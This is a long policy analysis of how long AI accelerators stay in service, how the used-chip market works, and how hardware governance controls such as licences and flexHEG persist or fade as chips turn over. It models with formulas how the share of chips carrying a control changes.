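Goedecke reports that AWS's chief executive, Garman, claimed in February 2026 that the company had never retired an A100 server. The oldest would have been more than five years old by then. If he was right, the early retirements Amazon recorded in late 2024 didn't include any A100 servers, though they may have included older accelerators. The claim is also striking because Garman was complaining about power limits that same month and, based on the figures in the table, an operator short of power might well have thrown out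 its A100s.

Amazon may have kept its A100 servers running because it couldn't buy enough new chips, or because the servers sit in older buildings that can't cool the newest racks, so nothing better competes for their power. Goedecke suggests that Amazon may also have had a stock of unused A100s and kept swapping them in. A server can stay in service for years while technicians replace the GPUs inside it, so the claim is weak evidence of how many individual chips have died.

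According to Goedecke, Google has publicly claimed to have eight-year-old TPUs in production at "100% utilization". This counts against the idea that heavy use kills a chip in three years, especially since the architect behind that idea supposedly worked at Google. But the claim doesn't show how many TPUs of that age Google has already scrapped.

Feeley, who writes about AI and business, quotes an October 2026 interview for Cheeky Pint's *Muse Wonder* (2026) in which Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said that even an H100 was worth more than it had been a year earlier because computing power was still scarce. Zuckerberg expected that after Meta had fully depreciated its GPUs, "we're probably still going to be using them for a while". This is a forecast from someone who has spent a great deal on GPUs, but rental prices support it. Asianet Newsable cites data published by the investment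 firm Andreessen Horowitz in which the cost of renting an H100 rose 35% in 2026.

Feeley is more cautious than Zuckerberg because an H100 will be worth far less in a glut. Under the replacement rule, a high rent is a good sign that somebody will keep running the H100, but a poor guide to whether that will be its present owner.

Nvidia's position has moved with the market since Jensen Huang's remark about giving Hoppers away. By autumn 2026 he had told an audience in Berlin that what people had thought was a four-year cycle was probably eight years, perhaps more, according to Multiplayer.it's *Le GPU non perdono valore*. He credited software updates that keep improving installed hardware and the large number of potential buyers. His eight-year figure is best read as a statement about demand, since Hopper chips didn't become twice as durable in the meantime.

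### A range for service life

The longest records for large groups of accelerators fall between five and eight years.

| Accelerators | Time in service | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Titan's GPUs | 2012 to 2019 | Oak Ridge moved to Summit |
| Summit's V100s, over 27,000 of them | 2018 to 2024 | The machine closed |
| AWS's A100 servers | Up to five or six years by February 2026 | None retired, according to AWS |
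| Google's oldest TPUs | Eight years | Still running when Google described them |

Goedecke, who gives the dates for Summit, found no sign that its operators had to replace all its GPUs. The two supercomputers are probably better evidence than the two company claims, because executives tend to talk about the old machines that still run. But supercomputers are publicly funded and laboratories retire them all at once, while a cloud company can retire its chips one rack at a time.

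A defensible estimate is that most accelerators now in data centers will run for five to eight years after installation. Some will fail much earlier. Judging by Titan's record, a few percent of well-cooled GPUs fail within three years. If every H100 fault in Meta's training run had been fatal, the three-year share would be about a quarter. Others will last longer than eight years, particularly where power is cheap and the work is undemanding. On this estimate, a control in the silicon of an accelerator installed in December 2026 would typically last until between late 2031 and late 2034. That is a long time to call "a few years", as the turnover argument does.

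A large jump in work per watt could cut the typical chip's life to less than five years, but only if manufacturers can supply enough new chips at a price that makes replacement worthwhile, and if nobody else wants to run the old ones. A collapse in the price of computing could have the same effect, since a chip that earns less than its electricity costs isn't worth running anywhere. Chip lives would then be similar to those in bitcoin mining, at around four years. Hardware problems are harder to rule out than the Titan results might suggest, because nobody has yet observed how a large fleet of 700-watt chips ages.

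Service lives would stretch toward eight years or beyond if new chips stayed scarce, or if higher interest rates made replacements more expensive to finance. A financial bust could have the same effect. Goedecke expects that if money became scarce, data centers would keep running their existing chips for six years or longer, because the chips would still earn more than they cost to run and their owners couldn't afford better ones.

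## Where old accelerators go, and what happens to their controls

An accelerator can have several uses and several owners in those five to eight years. The company that bought it may use it for less demanding work, lease it to another customer, or sell it to a refurbisher, who may ship it abroad. If it breaks, a technician may repair it or a dealer may strip it for parts. A control in the silicon can survive all of this, and only destroying the chip is certain to end it.

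### What owners did with old chips in 2026

Much of the evidence is about chips that stayed with their owners. Old accelerators often move from training to inference, where having the newest hardware matters less. *What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) quotes analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, who argue that an operator can make up for older chips by using more of them. They also think better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at launch.

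Customers have been renewing leases on old chips too. CoreWeave, which rents out GPUs, extended contracts for A100s to 2029, nine years after the chip came out, according to Centrum.cz's *Chcete pořádně vydělat?* (2026). CoreWeave says the old machines are already installed and running, while new capacity is scarce. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, describes customers renewing H100 leases at the rates they agreed two or three years earlier, in some cases through 2028. Some customers were also subletting parts of their clusters, so the person using a chip may have no contract with its owner.

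It is much harder to find out how many accelerators owners sell. *The Rise of Refurbished GPUs* (2026), a market report by the reseller Standard Mobile Company, estimates that AI upgrades displaced GPUs with a resale value of $4.2 billion in 2025 and 2026, but a reseller has a reason to describe a boom. The report also claims that the largest technology companies are removing clusters barely two years old, which is hard to reconcile with SemiAnalysis's report that most of the cloud providers it heard from had no Hopper chips coming off contract.

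In October 2026, Core 4 Solutions offered 300 racks containing 9,600 A100s on eBay for $59.7 million. Tom's Hardware's *IT vendor lists massive $60 million AI supercomputer on eBay* values the A100s at roughly $24 million, or $2,500 each. According to Soha's *Cụm máy tính AI gần 1.550 tỷ đồng được rao bán*, the seller said the machines came out of a large cloud. The seller closed the listing on 28 October because the machines were no longer available, but nobody confirmed a sale. AWS may never have retired an A100 server, as its chief executive claimed in February, but if the seller's account is right, a large cloud operator has retired thousands of A100s.

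Asking prices vary widely. Standard Mobile Company put used A100s at $2,800 to $4,500 in April, compared with $10,000 to $15,000 new in 2023. Stoa's *The market behind AI hardware*, the home page of a GPU marketplace, shows sample quotes, labeled illustrative, of $9,490 for an A100 and $25,860 for an H100. Stoa's A100 has 80 gigabytes of memory and the ones on eBay had 40, which explains some of the gap. Buyers and sellers have few shared prices to go by, although another marketplace for used H100s and A100s, Compute Exchange, opened in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Compute Exchange opens secondary market for used Nvidia H100 and A100 GPUs* (2026).

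Some old chips may go to China. Alpine Macro calls Chinese demand for AI chips "insatiable" and expects a black market to keep supplying it. *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026), a price report from Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), lists A100, H100 and H200 servers for rent in several regions. One owner wanted to rent out 64 H200 servers on a five-year contract, which would run until late 2031. SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000* lists an H100 server for sale at 3.4 million yuan, equal to 40 months' rent at the highest rate it gives for that model. SMM warns against reading much into a single quote, and the listings don't show how or when the machines reached China.

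Broken hardware also has buyers, at least among consumers. Engadget's *Your old GPU could be worth more than you think* (2026) says that even a long-dead graphics card can sell for parts. If broken data-center hardware also sells for parts, a dealer who takes apart a dead server may find working accelerators in it and sell them with their controls intact.

### The dispute over the secondary market

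Kshirsagar, who also gave the one-to-three-year estimate of chip life, makes the best-developed case against a strong resale market. His post *AI Chip Lifespans*, for Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy, responds to Nvidia's argument that old training chips move on to inference and then to general scientific computing. He thinks resale could justify depreciating chips over five or six years only if there were enough buyers, new chips did not flood the market, and rents were healthy, and he doubts all three conditions.

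He points out that Nvidia's data-center business brought in more than $115 billion a year, and that the companies likely to want its old chips had not grown nearly as fast. Most businesses rent AI from a large cloud company instead of running their own. Anyone who buys a used H100 also needs power, cooling, networking and expertise, and the companies that have these are largely the ones with old chips to sell. Standard Mobile Company's estimate of $4.2 billion supports him, since it is less than 4% of one year of that revenue.

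His worry about new supply comes from the car market. When Tesla cut the price of its new cars, used ones lost 25% to 30% of their value a year, because few people will buy a used car for the price of a new one. Nvidia can reduce the value of its older accelerators without cutting prices, because each new generation does more work for the money.

Kshirsagar uses rental prices to gauge resale demand, because renting a GPU is a close substitute for buying a used one. H100 rents had fallen from more than $8 an hour to about $2.50. On 17 December 2025, the price tracker Silicon Data listed the H100 at $2.10 an hour and the A100 at $1.35. He judged that these rates barely covered the cost of running the chips, and concluded that relying on a robust secondary market was "illusory".

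Rents have since risen, which counts against his view. Silicon Data's own figures show the H100's rental price rising from just under $2 an hour at the start of 2026 to nearly $3 by August, according to 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升*. SemiAnalysis found that one-year H100 contracts cost 40% more than at their low point in October 2025.

Reports on the Andreessen Horowitz data differ on the size of the rise. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) gives 54% for the H100, while Asianet Newsable gives 35%. They may be using different measures, because Asianet Newsable also compares current rents with those implied by a six-year depreciation schedule. According to the Russian report, H100 rents first fell to about 23% below their January level and began to climb only in May. Kshirsagar was therefore writing when the market was already weak and would decline further before it recovered.

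His argument still fits the oldest chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks the prices that 75 providers post. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median price for the oldest group of GPUs fell from $1.77 to $1.06 an hour. For GPUs from 2020 to 2023, which include the A100 and H100, it rose from $1.35 to $1.60. These figures are rough because the listings behind each median change from month to month, but demand for old chips seems to weaken somewhere below the A100. Some demand remains even there. According to the Russian report, 32-gigabyte V100s, a model almost ten years old, have started selling at a premium of about $200.

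The Andreessen Horowitz data do not separate demand for computing from shortages of chips, buildings and electricity, so they can't show whether the secondary market would survive a glut.

Kshirsagar himself expects old chips to find buyers, but at prices too low to justify their value in company accounts. A glut like the one he describes might spread chips with built-in controls more widely than the 2026 shortage has. Cloud companies keep their old chips when rental prices are high. If rental prices fell, they would have more reason to sell, and smaller organizations could afford the chips, as long as these were still worth the electricity needed to run them.

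### From a few known owners to many

Resale lengthens a chip's service life by moving it to someone with cheaper power or less demanding work. It can also lead the first owner to replace the chip sooner. In the invented figures used earlier, the owner kept an old chip that left 7 a year because the expensive new one left only 5. If selling the old chip brings in the equivalent of 3 a year, replacing it leaves 8, so the owner replaces it. A large data center can therefore replace its chips quickly while the controls in them keep working elsewhere.

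The new owners may be much smaller. The racks on eBay held 1,200 machines with eight A100s each, so a dealer who split them up could supply as many as 1,200 buyers. If those chips had a control, some buyers might not know about it, particularly if it did nothing noticeable until a check failed. Small buyers would also find it harder to get the control removed. Firmware without the control needs the manufacturer's signature, and a company that orders tens of thousands of chips a year has far more influence over the manufacturer than someone with eight used ones.

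Licensing schemes can depend on large companies owning the chips. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, describes an operating licence that a manufacturer could add to existing chips with a firmware update. Petrie considers the paperwork manageable because large companies own most AI chips and can handle the reporting. A second-hand buyer would have to learn that the scheme exists and apply for licences chip by chip, perhaps to a foreign government. Petrie would also let the regulator stop licensing chips that an inspector finds missing. If the seller never reported the sale, the regulator could mistake a legitimate buyer's chip for a stolen one and stop licensing it, and the chip would stop working.

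Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who wants stronger controls, argues in *The Closing Window* that governments could find most AI computing power today because it is in relatively few large data centers. But the number of chips elsewhere is growing, and enough untracked ones would allow a large, unmonitored training run. Barnett thinks widespread dispersal might be effectively irreversible. He thinks chips in hidden facilities would be easier to recover, though only with a lot of political support.

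He recommends that governments limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent from the cloud instead. That would keep the chips in large data centers for their first job. It would do less about a small buyer who gets them second-hand four years later, unless governments also restricted resale. (The duties that come with re-export belong to "Laws and contracts that decide what new chips must include".)

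Controls become harder to enforce and to end as chips disperse, because a government that has lost track of a chip can't inspect it or tell its owner how to get the control removed.

### Census, registration and recall

Many powerful chips without the mechanism would already exist when flexHEG production began. To deal with them, Aarne and Petrie suggest starting with a census based on chip makers' records and any government registries. They expect it to find nearly all of these chips, because a few multinational companies own the vast majority and must keep export records. The census would be less likely to find a government's secret data center, or chips whose owners had falsified their records under government pressure.

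Owners would then have to register the chips. Inspectors would visit at random to check that the registered owner still had each chip and was not using it in a powerful unregistered cluster. Aarne and Petrie would set the performance threshold for registration fairly low, since a registry costs little and makes it easier to extend oversight to weaker chips later. They hope "some fraction" of the chips could also go back for a flexHEG retrofit, but they don't estimate how many. They consider recalling consumer GPUs impractical.

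A busy secondary market would make all of this harder, because a manufacturer's records show who first bought a chip and become less useful each time the chip is resold. A government that wanted a census of chips would do better to conduct it while the large cloud companies still had most of them.

Adding controls by replacing accelerators would be slow. Petrie and Aarne estimate that accelerators with integrated flexHEG hardware would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of design work to replace other accelerators in frontier development. Petrie thinks firmware licensing could reach both new and existing chips within 12 months in the best case, though it would offer weaker protection than purpose-built hardware.

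Someone still has to get the owners to install the update. Petrie prefers a legal requirement. Failing that, governments could make the update a condition of easier export approval for future purchases, and manufacturers could make it a condition of the warranty. These incentives might work on a cloud company that buys new chips every year, but they would have little effect on someone who buys used chips with no warranty.

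Recall and retrofit are a problem for the turnover argument, which assumes that the decision whether chips will have a control is made with each new generation. A government could use a retrofit to add a control to chips partway through their lives, including chips whose designers had decided against one. However, the registry that Aarne and Petrie want for enforcement might also help the argument's supporters, because an authority could use its list of owners to send out firmware that removes a control.

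They also propose that owners send failed flexHEG devices to a trusted facility for destruction. That would end the controls for good and keep the devices out of the market for parts.

### When nobody maintains the control

A chip may still be running after everyone responsible for its controls has stopped supporting them. The manufacturer may stop writing firmware for it, the regulator may lose its budget, or the states behind a treaty may let it lapse. Depending largely on its design, an abandoned control could stop the chip, keep producing reports that no one reads, or keep enforcing its old rules with flaws that nobody fixes.

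| Design | What has to continue | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Operating licence | New licences | The chip stops or slows down |
| FlexHEG with compulsory updates | New firmware, or extensions of the old | The chip locks, or falls back on minimal rules if it has them |
| Location check that the chip must pass to run | The servers that check it | The chip stops |
| Location or usage reports that block nothing | Someone to read the reports | The chip runs normally |
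| FlexHEG with optional updates | Nothing | The old rules stay in force, flaws included |
| Fixed rule in the silicon | Nothing | The rule stays in force until the chip is scrap |

In Petrie's design, a licence is a small signed file that gives one chip a set number of clock cycles. The paper's example allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which a chip running at two billion cycles a second would use up in just under six days.

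If a regulator were closing down, the manufacturer would have to sign new firmware without the licence check to release the chips permanently. One very large final licence would not be enough, because in Petrie's basic design the chip loses any unused cycles when it powers off, so the licence would last only until the next power cut or repair. If the manufacturer had also stopped supporting the chip, a working accelerator could become useless.

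Even if somebody keeps issuing licences, a chip could run out of space to record them. To prevent reuse, the chip might permanently record each licence in a small secure memory, which Petrie thinks might have only tens or hundreds of unused bits. If each licence took one bit and 100 bits were free, each licence would have to last about a month for the chip to run for eight years. Petrie suggests issuing larger licences less often, which would also give owners more time if the regulator disappeared.

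A flexHEG with compulsory updates could stop almost as quickly. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the first versions of its firmware might expire after a month, so engineers could fix bugs fast, and that later versions could last longer. Owners would therefore have the least time to react if the scheme collapsed early, when collapse is perhaps most likely.

Controls that only report burden the owner much less. Aarne and Petrie expect owners to cooperate with a verification-only flexHEG because refusing would bring some penalty. If the penalty disappeared, owners could ignore the control, and a second-hand buyer might never notice it. But the chip could still produce the reports, so a later government could demand them again without changing the hardware.

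Optional updates protect owners from new restrictions, because nobody can force them to install a stricter ruleset. But as Aarne and Petrie note, nobody can force them to fix flaws in the original firmware either. Once the manufacturer stops issuing updates, even a careful owner can't get a fix. A flaw might make the control weaker than the authorities believe, or it might make the chip block a harmless job, and the owner might have nobody to complain to.

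How soon a chip reaches this point depends on how long its manufacturer keeps signing firmware for it. The warranty is only a rough guide to this, because it is mainly a promise to repair or replace hardware, and a manufacturer might issue firmware for much longer. SMM's *H200 Cluster Demand Emerges, Whole-machine Warranty Premium* describes a server with eight of Nvidia's H20 chips on sale in South China with a three-year warranty, which the buyer could pay to extend. If that server runs for five to eight years, the basic warranty will cover only the first three.

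In *AI’s GPU Refresh Cycle Is Becoming a Stranded-Capital Problem*, Vincent (2026) reports that Linda Li, of the recycling company Re-Teck, thinks operators should plan what will happen to AI hardware after they stop using it before they first deploy it. She is concerned about the money they could lose on old equipment, but her advice clearly also applies to chips that stop working without a licence. The manufacturer could most easily prepare the firmware that removes the control while it still has engineers working on that chip.

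## How fast a discontinued control fades from the installed base

A control in a chip's silicon typically lasts for the five to eight years that the chip runs. How much a discontinued control still matters depends on what share of the installed base has it, where the installed base is all the accelerators in use at a given time. After chip makers drop a control, that share falls as owners retire chips that have it and add new ones that don't. At recent growth rates, adding new chips lowers the share much more than retiring old ones.

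### A model of the controlled share

Suppose every accelerator in use at year 0 has the control and no accelerator made later does. After t years, the controlled share of the installed base is

share = S(t) / G^t

where S(t) is the fraction of the original chips still running and G is the factor by which the installed base grows each year.

Say 1,000 chips are running when the control is discontinued, all of them with the control, and 700 are still running three years later, so S(3) = 0.7. If owners have only replaced the 300 chips they retired, the installed base is still 1,000 chips and the controlled share is 70%. If the base has grown 2.5-fold each year, it now contains 1,000 × 2.5³ = 15,625 chips, and the same 700 controlled chips make up about 4.5% of it.

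A three-year survival rate of 70% is somewhat low for chips that mostly run for five to eight years, but a higher rate changes the result little. If 95% were still running, chips with the control would make up 6.1% of the installed base instead of 4.5%. The growth rate matters much more. If the base grew 1.5-fold a year instead of 2.5-fold, with survival still at 70%, their share after three years would be 21%.

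If owners retire the same fraction of the original chips every year and 70% are left after three years, retirement alone takes almost six years to halve those chips' share of the installed base. If the installed base also grows 2.5-fold a year, the share halves about every eight months.

### How fast the installed base is growing

The best public figures on growth come from Epoch AI, which estimates chip sales from company accounts, analysts' reports and press coverage. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts different chips into H100-equivalents by dividing the number of 8-bit operations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do. Google's TPU v7 can do about 2.3 times as many as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. These are theoretical peak speeds, and a chip's real performance may be quite different.

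By this measure, the computing power of all AI chips sold to date grew 2.6-fold from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report on Epoch's estimates. The 2.5 in the example is therefore close to the current rate.

According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power that chip makers sell each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, after growing roughly sixfold in 2023, when the H100 was new. If sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate, so the two recent figures are consistent. An earlier Epoch AI trend of 3.3-fold a year is probably too high to use now, because it covers sales since 2022 and includes the 2023 surge. It would put the controlled share after three years at about 2%.

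The number of chips grows more slowly than their computing power, because new chips are more powerful. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to 9.2 million accelerators sold by the end of September 2024 and 19.3 million a year later, a 2.1-fold increase. Their computing power grew 3.3-fold over the same year, from 5.0 million to 16.5 million H100-equivalents. The real growth was slightly lower, because the estimates leave out chips that AMD, Amazon and Huawei sold before 2024. Epoch AI also estimates that between the second and third quarters of 2026, Broadcom's shipments of TPUs to Google and others rose by about 65% in chips but doubled in computing power.

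Growth is faster still when measured by the capacity to run AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps. Epoch estimates how many agent requests each chip could serve at once, assuming every request draws on a long stretch of text already in memory. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that this capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year, because newer chips also have better memory and faster connections. When Epoch checked the estimate with a real model, Nvidia's GB300 reached only about half the calculated output.

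Here is the formula with each of these growth rates, using 89% survival after one year and 70% after three.

| What is counted | Yearly growth | Controlled share after one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any measure, if the base does not grow | 1.0 | 89% | 70% |
| Chips (year to September 2025) | 2.1 | 42% | 7.6% |
| Peak computing power (year to mid-2026) | 2.6 | 34% | 4.0% |
| Capacity to run agents (year to mid-2026) | 4.6 | 19% | 0.7% |

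The three-year figure for agents is too low because Epoch expects that growth to slow. Moving from Nvidia's H200 to the GB300 raised a single GPU's capacity eightfold, but the next step, to the VR200, should raise it only about 2.2-fold.

The relevant row depends on the purpose of the control. We would count chips to know how many machines an authority could still switch off, but computing power is a better measure for a limit on training large models.

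A chip's share of the world's AI computing power can fall quickly even while it is still selling. Epoch AI estimates that the H100 and the closely related H200 made up 59% of all the AI computing power sold by the end of September 2024. A year later their share was 26%, although buyers had bought another 1.4 million of them. If only these two models had contained a control, the share of computing power under that control would have fallen by more than half in a year, while the number of controlled chips rose by almost half.

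### Corrections to the growth rate

Epoch's totals include every chip sold, including those since retired. If the total goes from 100 to 260 and owners retire 10 of the original 100, the installed base grows 2.5-fold, not 2.6-fold. The correction is small because most chips are new. At 2.6-fold annual growth, chips sold in the past two years supply 85% of the computing power, even if nobody retires a chip.

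The delay between selling a chip and running it matters more. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at around 20 million H100-equivalents. About 16 million would have been running if installation took one quarter, and about 12 million if it took two. So if chip makers had dropped a control at the end of 2025, the number of controlled chips in use would have kept rising for several months while operators installed the ones they had already bought.

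Growth could also slow. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and data centers to approach $1 trillion in 2026, but saw no guarantee that it would keep growing rapidly afterwards. Its figures for new sales show some signs of a slowdown since 2024, but these are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's Rubin chips.

If growth in chip sales slowed, the control's share would fall much more slowly. Suppose the installed base has 100 units of computing power at year 0. At 2.6-fold annual growth, chip makers sold about 62 of those units in the past year. If they kept selling 62 units a year, they would add about 185 units in three years. With 70 of the original units still running, the controlled share would then be about 27%, compared with 4% if the growth had continued.

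### Who benefits from dilution

At recent growth rates, about 95% of the world's computing power would be outside a discontinued control within three years, so a government that wanted to use the control to monitor or limit AI development would lose most of its ability to do so. This would reassure people who worry that the control gives governments too much power over AI in general.

A fall in the share of installed chips that have the control doesn't help the owner of a controlled chip. If the chip needs a new licence every week, its owner still has to get one, however many other people have bought chips that don't need one.

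A small share can also be a lot of computing power. Suppose all the accelerators sold by September 2025 had carried a control, and 70% of their computing power was still in use three years later. The controlled chips would then supply 11.6 million H100-equivalents, all of which an authority that still had the keys could switch off. At 2.5-fold annual growth, this would be only 4.5% of the total, but more than twice the computing power of all the accelerators that Epoch AI counts as sold by September 2024.

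The growth rate also differs between owners. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power available to OpenAI grew around fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025. If that rate continued, a discontinued control would cover about 1% of OpenAI's computing power after three years. A university that only replaces the chips it retires would still have the control on 70% of its chips. A small company that bought its accelerators second-hand and can't afford more might still have it on every chip. A discontinued control would therefore fade first among the developers of the most capable models, who are usually its main targets, and last among small owners.

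If production of new chips stops completely, the share stays at 100%. The installed base shrinks as owners retire controlled chips, but no uncontrolled ones replace them. In the formula, G^t then equals S(t), so the share is S(t)/S(t) = 1. Owners would probably also keep their chips running longer.

An agreement to make AI safer could stop chip production, just as a war could. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites work by Barnett and colleagues on monitoring electricity use to verify that chip factories have shut down. If governments put a control into all new chips and later agreed to close the factories, there would be no newer chips without the control to replace them. The control would then last until the chips wore out or somebody with the keys released them.

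### When later generations keep the control

So far the control has ended at year 0. If it carries over into later generations, the time from the sale of the first controlled chip to the retirement of the last is roughly

T = n·c + L

where n is the number of generations with the control, c is the number of years for which each generation is on sale, and L is the number of years for which the last chip runs. If each generation is on sale for two years and the last chip runs for six, a control in one generation lasts 2 + 6 = 8 years. A control in five generations lasts 10 + 6 = 16 years.

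Two years is a reasonable figure for the time between generations, but makers keep selling one generation after the next goes on sale. In Epoch AI's estimates, sales of the H100 began in the third quarter of 2022 and sales of the B200, the first Blackwell chip, began in the fourth quarter of 2024. Nvidia was still selling H100s and H200s in October 2025, when the estimates end. It sold almost a third of all the H100s and H200s in these estimates after Blackwell went on sale.

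This overlap makes the control last longer. If a new generation arrives every 2¼ years and each stays on sale for 3¼ years, a control built into one generation lasts about nine years, and one built into five generations lasts about 18. Year 0 of the first formula also comes later than the launch of the first chip without the control, because buyers keep adding controlled chips to the installed base until the older model goes off sale.

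For an opponent of the control, the value of n is the big uncertainty. A simple way to estimate it is to assume that each new generation keeps the control with probability p. The first generation has it for certain, the second has it with probability p, the third with probability p², and so on. The expected number of generations is therefore

1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p)

| Chance that each new generation keeps the control | Expected generations | Expected years until the last chip retires (c = 2, L = 6) |
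|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 10 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 26 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 46 |

At p = 0.5, chip turnover removes controls roughly as its supporters hope. At p = 0.9, a control that people introduce in their forties would probably last into their retirement, even though chip makers could drop it every two years.

Not knowing p should make us expect the control to last longer. Suppose p is equally likely to be 0.5 or 0.9. The expected number of generations is two if p is 0.5 and ten if p is 0.9, so overall it is six. This is more than the 3.3 or so we would get from the average p of 0.7, because the control lasts so much longer when p is high.

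The model also treats each decision as separate from the last, which is probably wrong. A control that has survived five generations may have become part of standard designs and of other countries' laws, so that p rises over time. It could also fall, for example if the emergency that led to the control is over. (The causes of a high or low p belong to "How designs and standards carry a control into the next generation" and "Laws and contracts that decide what new chips must include".)

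A faster release schedule would end the control sooner only if people reconsidered the control more often. If c fell from two years to one and p stayed at 0.9, the expected time would fall from 26 years to 16. But if designers copied the control into the extra generation without discussing it, the control would last about as long as before.

The two formulas together suggest that n, the number of generations that keep the control, matters more than L, the life of an individual chip. After six years of 2.5-fold annual growth, with about half of the original chips still running, a discontinued control would cover only 0.2% of the installed base. Measured by share, the control is effectively gone two or three years after the last generation with it goes off sale, and how long it lasts before then depends on n. L matters mainly to the owners of the last controlled chips.

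### How long it takes to phase a control in

The same arithmetic applies when chip makers introduce a control. If no chip has it at year 0 and every later chip does, S(t)/G^t is the share of the installed base without the control at year t. If 70% of the year-0 chips survive for three years and the installed base grows 2.5-fold each year, the new control would cover about 95% of the installed base after those three years.

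Proponents of controls are less optimistic, mainly because work on the hardware has to start long before year 0. O'Gara and colleagues argue that researchers can't wait for a danger to appear before they start, because hardware changes take so long to reach commercial production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* estimates 18 months to four years for development by leading chip companies, then another four years until deployment is widespread enough, for a total of 5½ to eight years. It takes this estimate from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers published in January 2024, before most of today's accelerators existed.

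The four years for deployment seem long compared with the formula's results. If owners retire chips at the rate in the examples, about 62% of the original chips still run after four years. By then, a new control would cover 95% of the installed base if the base grew only 1.9-fold a year, and about 99% at the current 2.6-fold growth in computing power. Aarne and colleagues either assumed slower growth or expected some makers to keep selling chips without the control for a while. The second explanation is quite plausible, because the formula assumes that every company switches on the same day.

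If only some companies add a control, its coverage never gets close to 100%. Nvidia's chips account for just over 60% of AI computing power. If Nvidia alone added a control and its share of sales stayed at 60%, the control would cover about 57% of the installed base after three years and never much more than 60%. Likewise, if every company except Nvidia dropped a control, most of the world's AI computing power would still have it.

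Development time also matters because the stock of chips without the control keeps growing. At 2.6-fold growth a year, their total computing power increases by about 8% for each month of delay. It would multiply by about four over eighteen months of development, and by 46 over four years if growth continued for that long. Delay also matters because, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, governments can impose a control on nearly all new chips only while a few companies make them, and that period may not last much longer than the development work.

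The older chips could undermine the control even when they are a small share of the total. In the earlier example, the 4.5% left after three years was 11.6 million H100-equivalents, while O'Gara and colleagues describe a frontier developer that uses more than 100,000 H100s. Frontier training will need more computing power by then, but the leftover chips could still support several large training runs if someone gathered enough of them in one place.

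People who want to avoid the control would also seek out old chips. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites a US Justice Department case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s between October 2024 and May 2025. At Epoch's price of $25,000 a chip, that is about 6,400 chips. Gomes supports controls such as flexHEG but lists older hardware among the practical problems their supporters have to solve. He also points out that people can run and modify small open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, on consumer hardware. A control in new data-center accelerators would not affect those machines.

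American mobile phones are a real case of a feature being phased in through turnover. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US phone companies, wanted emergency services to be able to locate people who called 911 from a mobile phone. Carriers could use equipment in the network or in the phone, such as a GPS receiver. Under the FCC's general schedule, carriers that chose the phone had to include the feature in every new digital phone they activated from the end of 2002, although several negotiated later dates for this step. They also had to ensure that 95% of their subscribers' phones were location-capable by 31 December 2005.

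That left at most three years for turnover to do the rest. If the number of phones in use had stayed the same, customers could have kept no more than 5% of the phones without the feature. If the number had grown by half over those three years, they could have kept 7.5%. (The real target was a little easier, because some phones sold before the end of 2002 already had the feature.)

Sprint Nextel, Alltel and US Cellular all missed the deadline and asked for more time, saying that many customers were happy with their old phones and did not want new ones. In January 2007, more than a year after the deadline, the FCC refused to excuse the three companies. The carriers could decide which phones to sell, but they had much less influence over when customers replaced working ones.

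Carriers that located callers through the network did not have to wait for customers to replace their phones. A chip control that worked mostly through outside servers, using keys that chips already have, could likewise be introduced without waiting for owners to replace their chips.

A new control should spread faster through accelerators than it did through phones, as long as the installed base keeps growing so fast. At 2.5-fold growth a year, a control in every new chip would cover 95% of the base in about 3.3 years, even if owners retired no old chips. If growth stopped, coverage would depend on owners retiring old chips, as it did with phones. If they retired 30% of the old chips within three years, only 30% of the installed base would have the new control by then.

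## How designs and standards carry a control into the next generation

How long a control lasts depends mostly on p, the chance that each new generation keeps it. Engineers reuse much of the previous design, and leaving out a part that works can take more effort than keeping it. The turnover argument would be most convincing if engineers designed every generation from scratch, because a control would then get into the new chip only if somebody decided to put it there.

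### Why engineers keep a part that works

Designers build a large chip from blocks, which are circuit designs for particular jobs. A company may reuse its own blocks or license them from others. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes a new kind of block that stops an accelerator from running without a licence. He argues that adding it would be standard procedure, because modern chips already contain many third-party blocks.

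The habit of reusing tested designs would also help a control get into the next chip. Somebody has to pay to design and test the control before it first ships. After that, the company has a tested design, and copying it may be the easier choice.

Removing the blocks wouldn't save much space either. Each of Petrie's blocks needs about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them need 400 million, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Engineers who wanted room for more arithmetic would probably look for space elsewhere first.

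Engineers carry firmware over in much the same way, and other software comes to rely on it. Suppose the driver, the software a computer uses to operate the GPU, waits for a signed reply from a security processor before it sends the GPU any work. If engineers removed that processor, they would have to change the driver, and customers would have to change any of their own software that checked the reply. The company would also have to test whether the removal had broken anything else.

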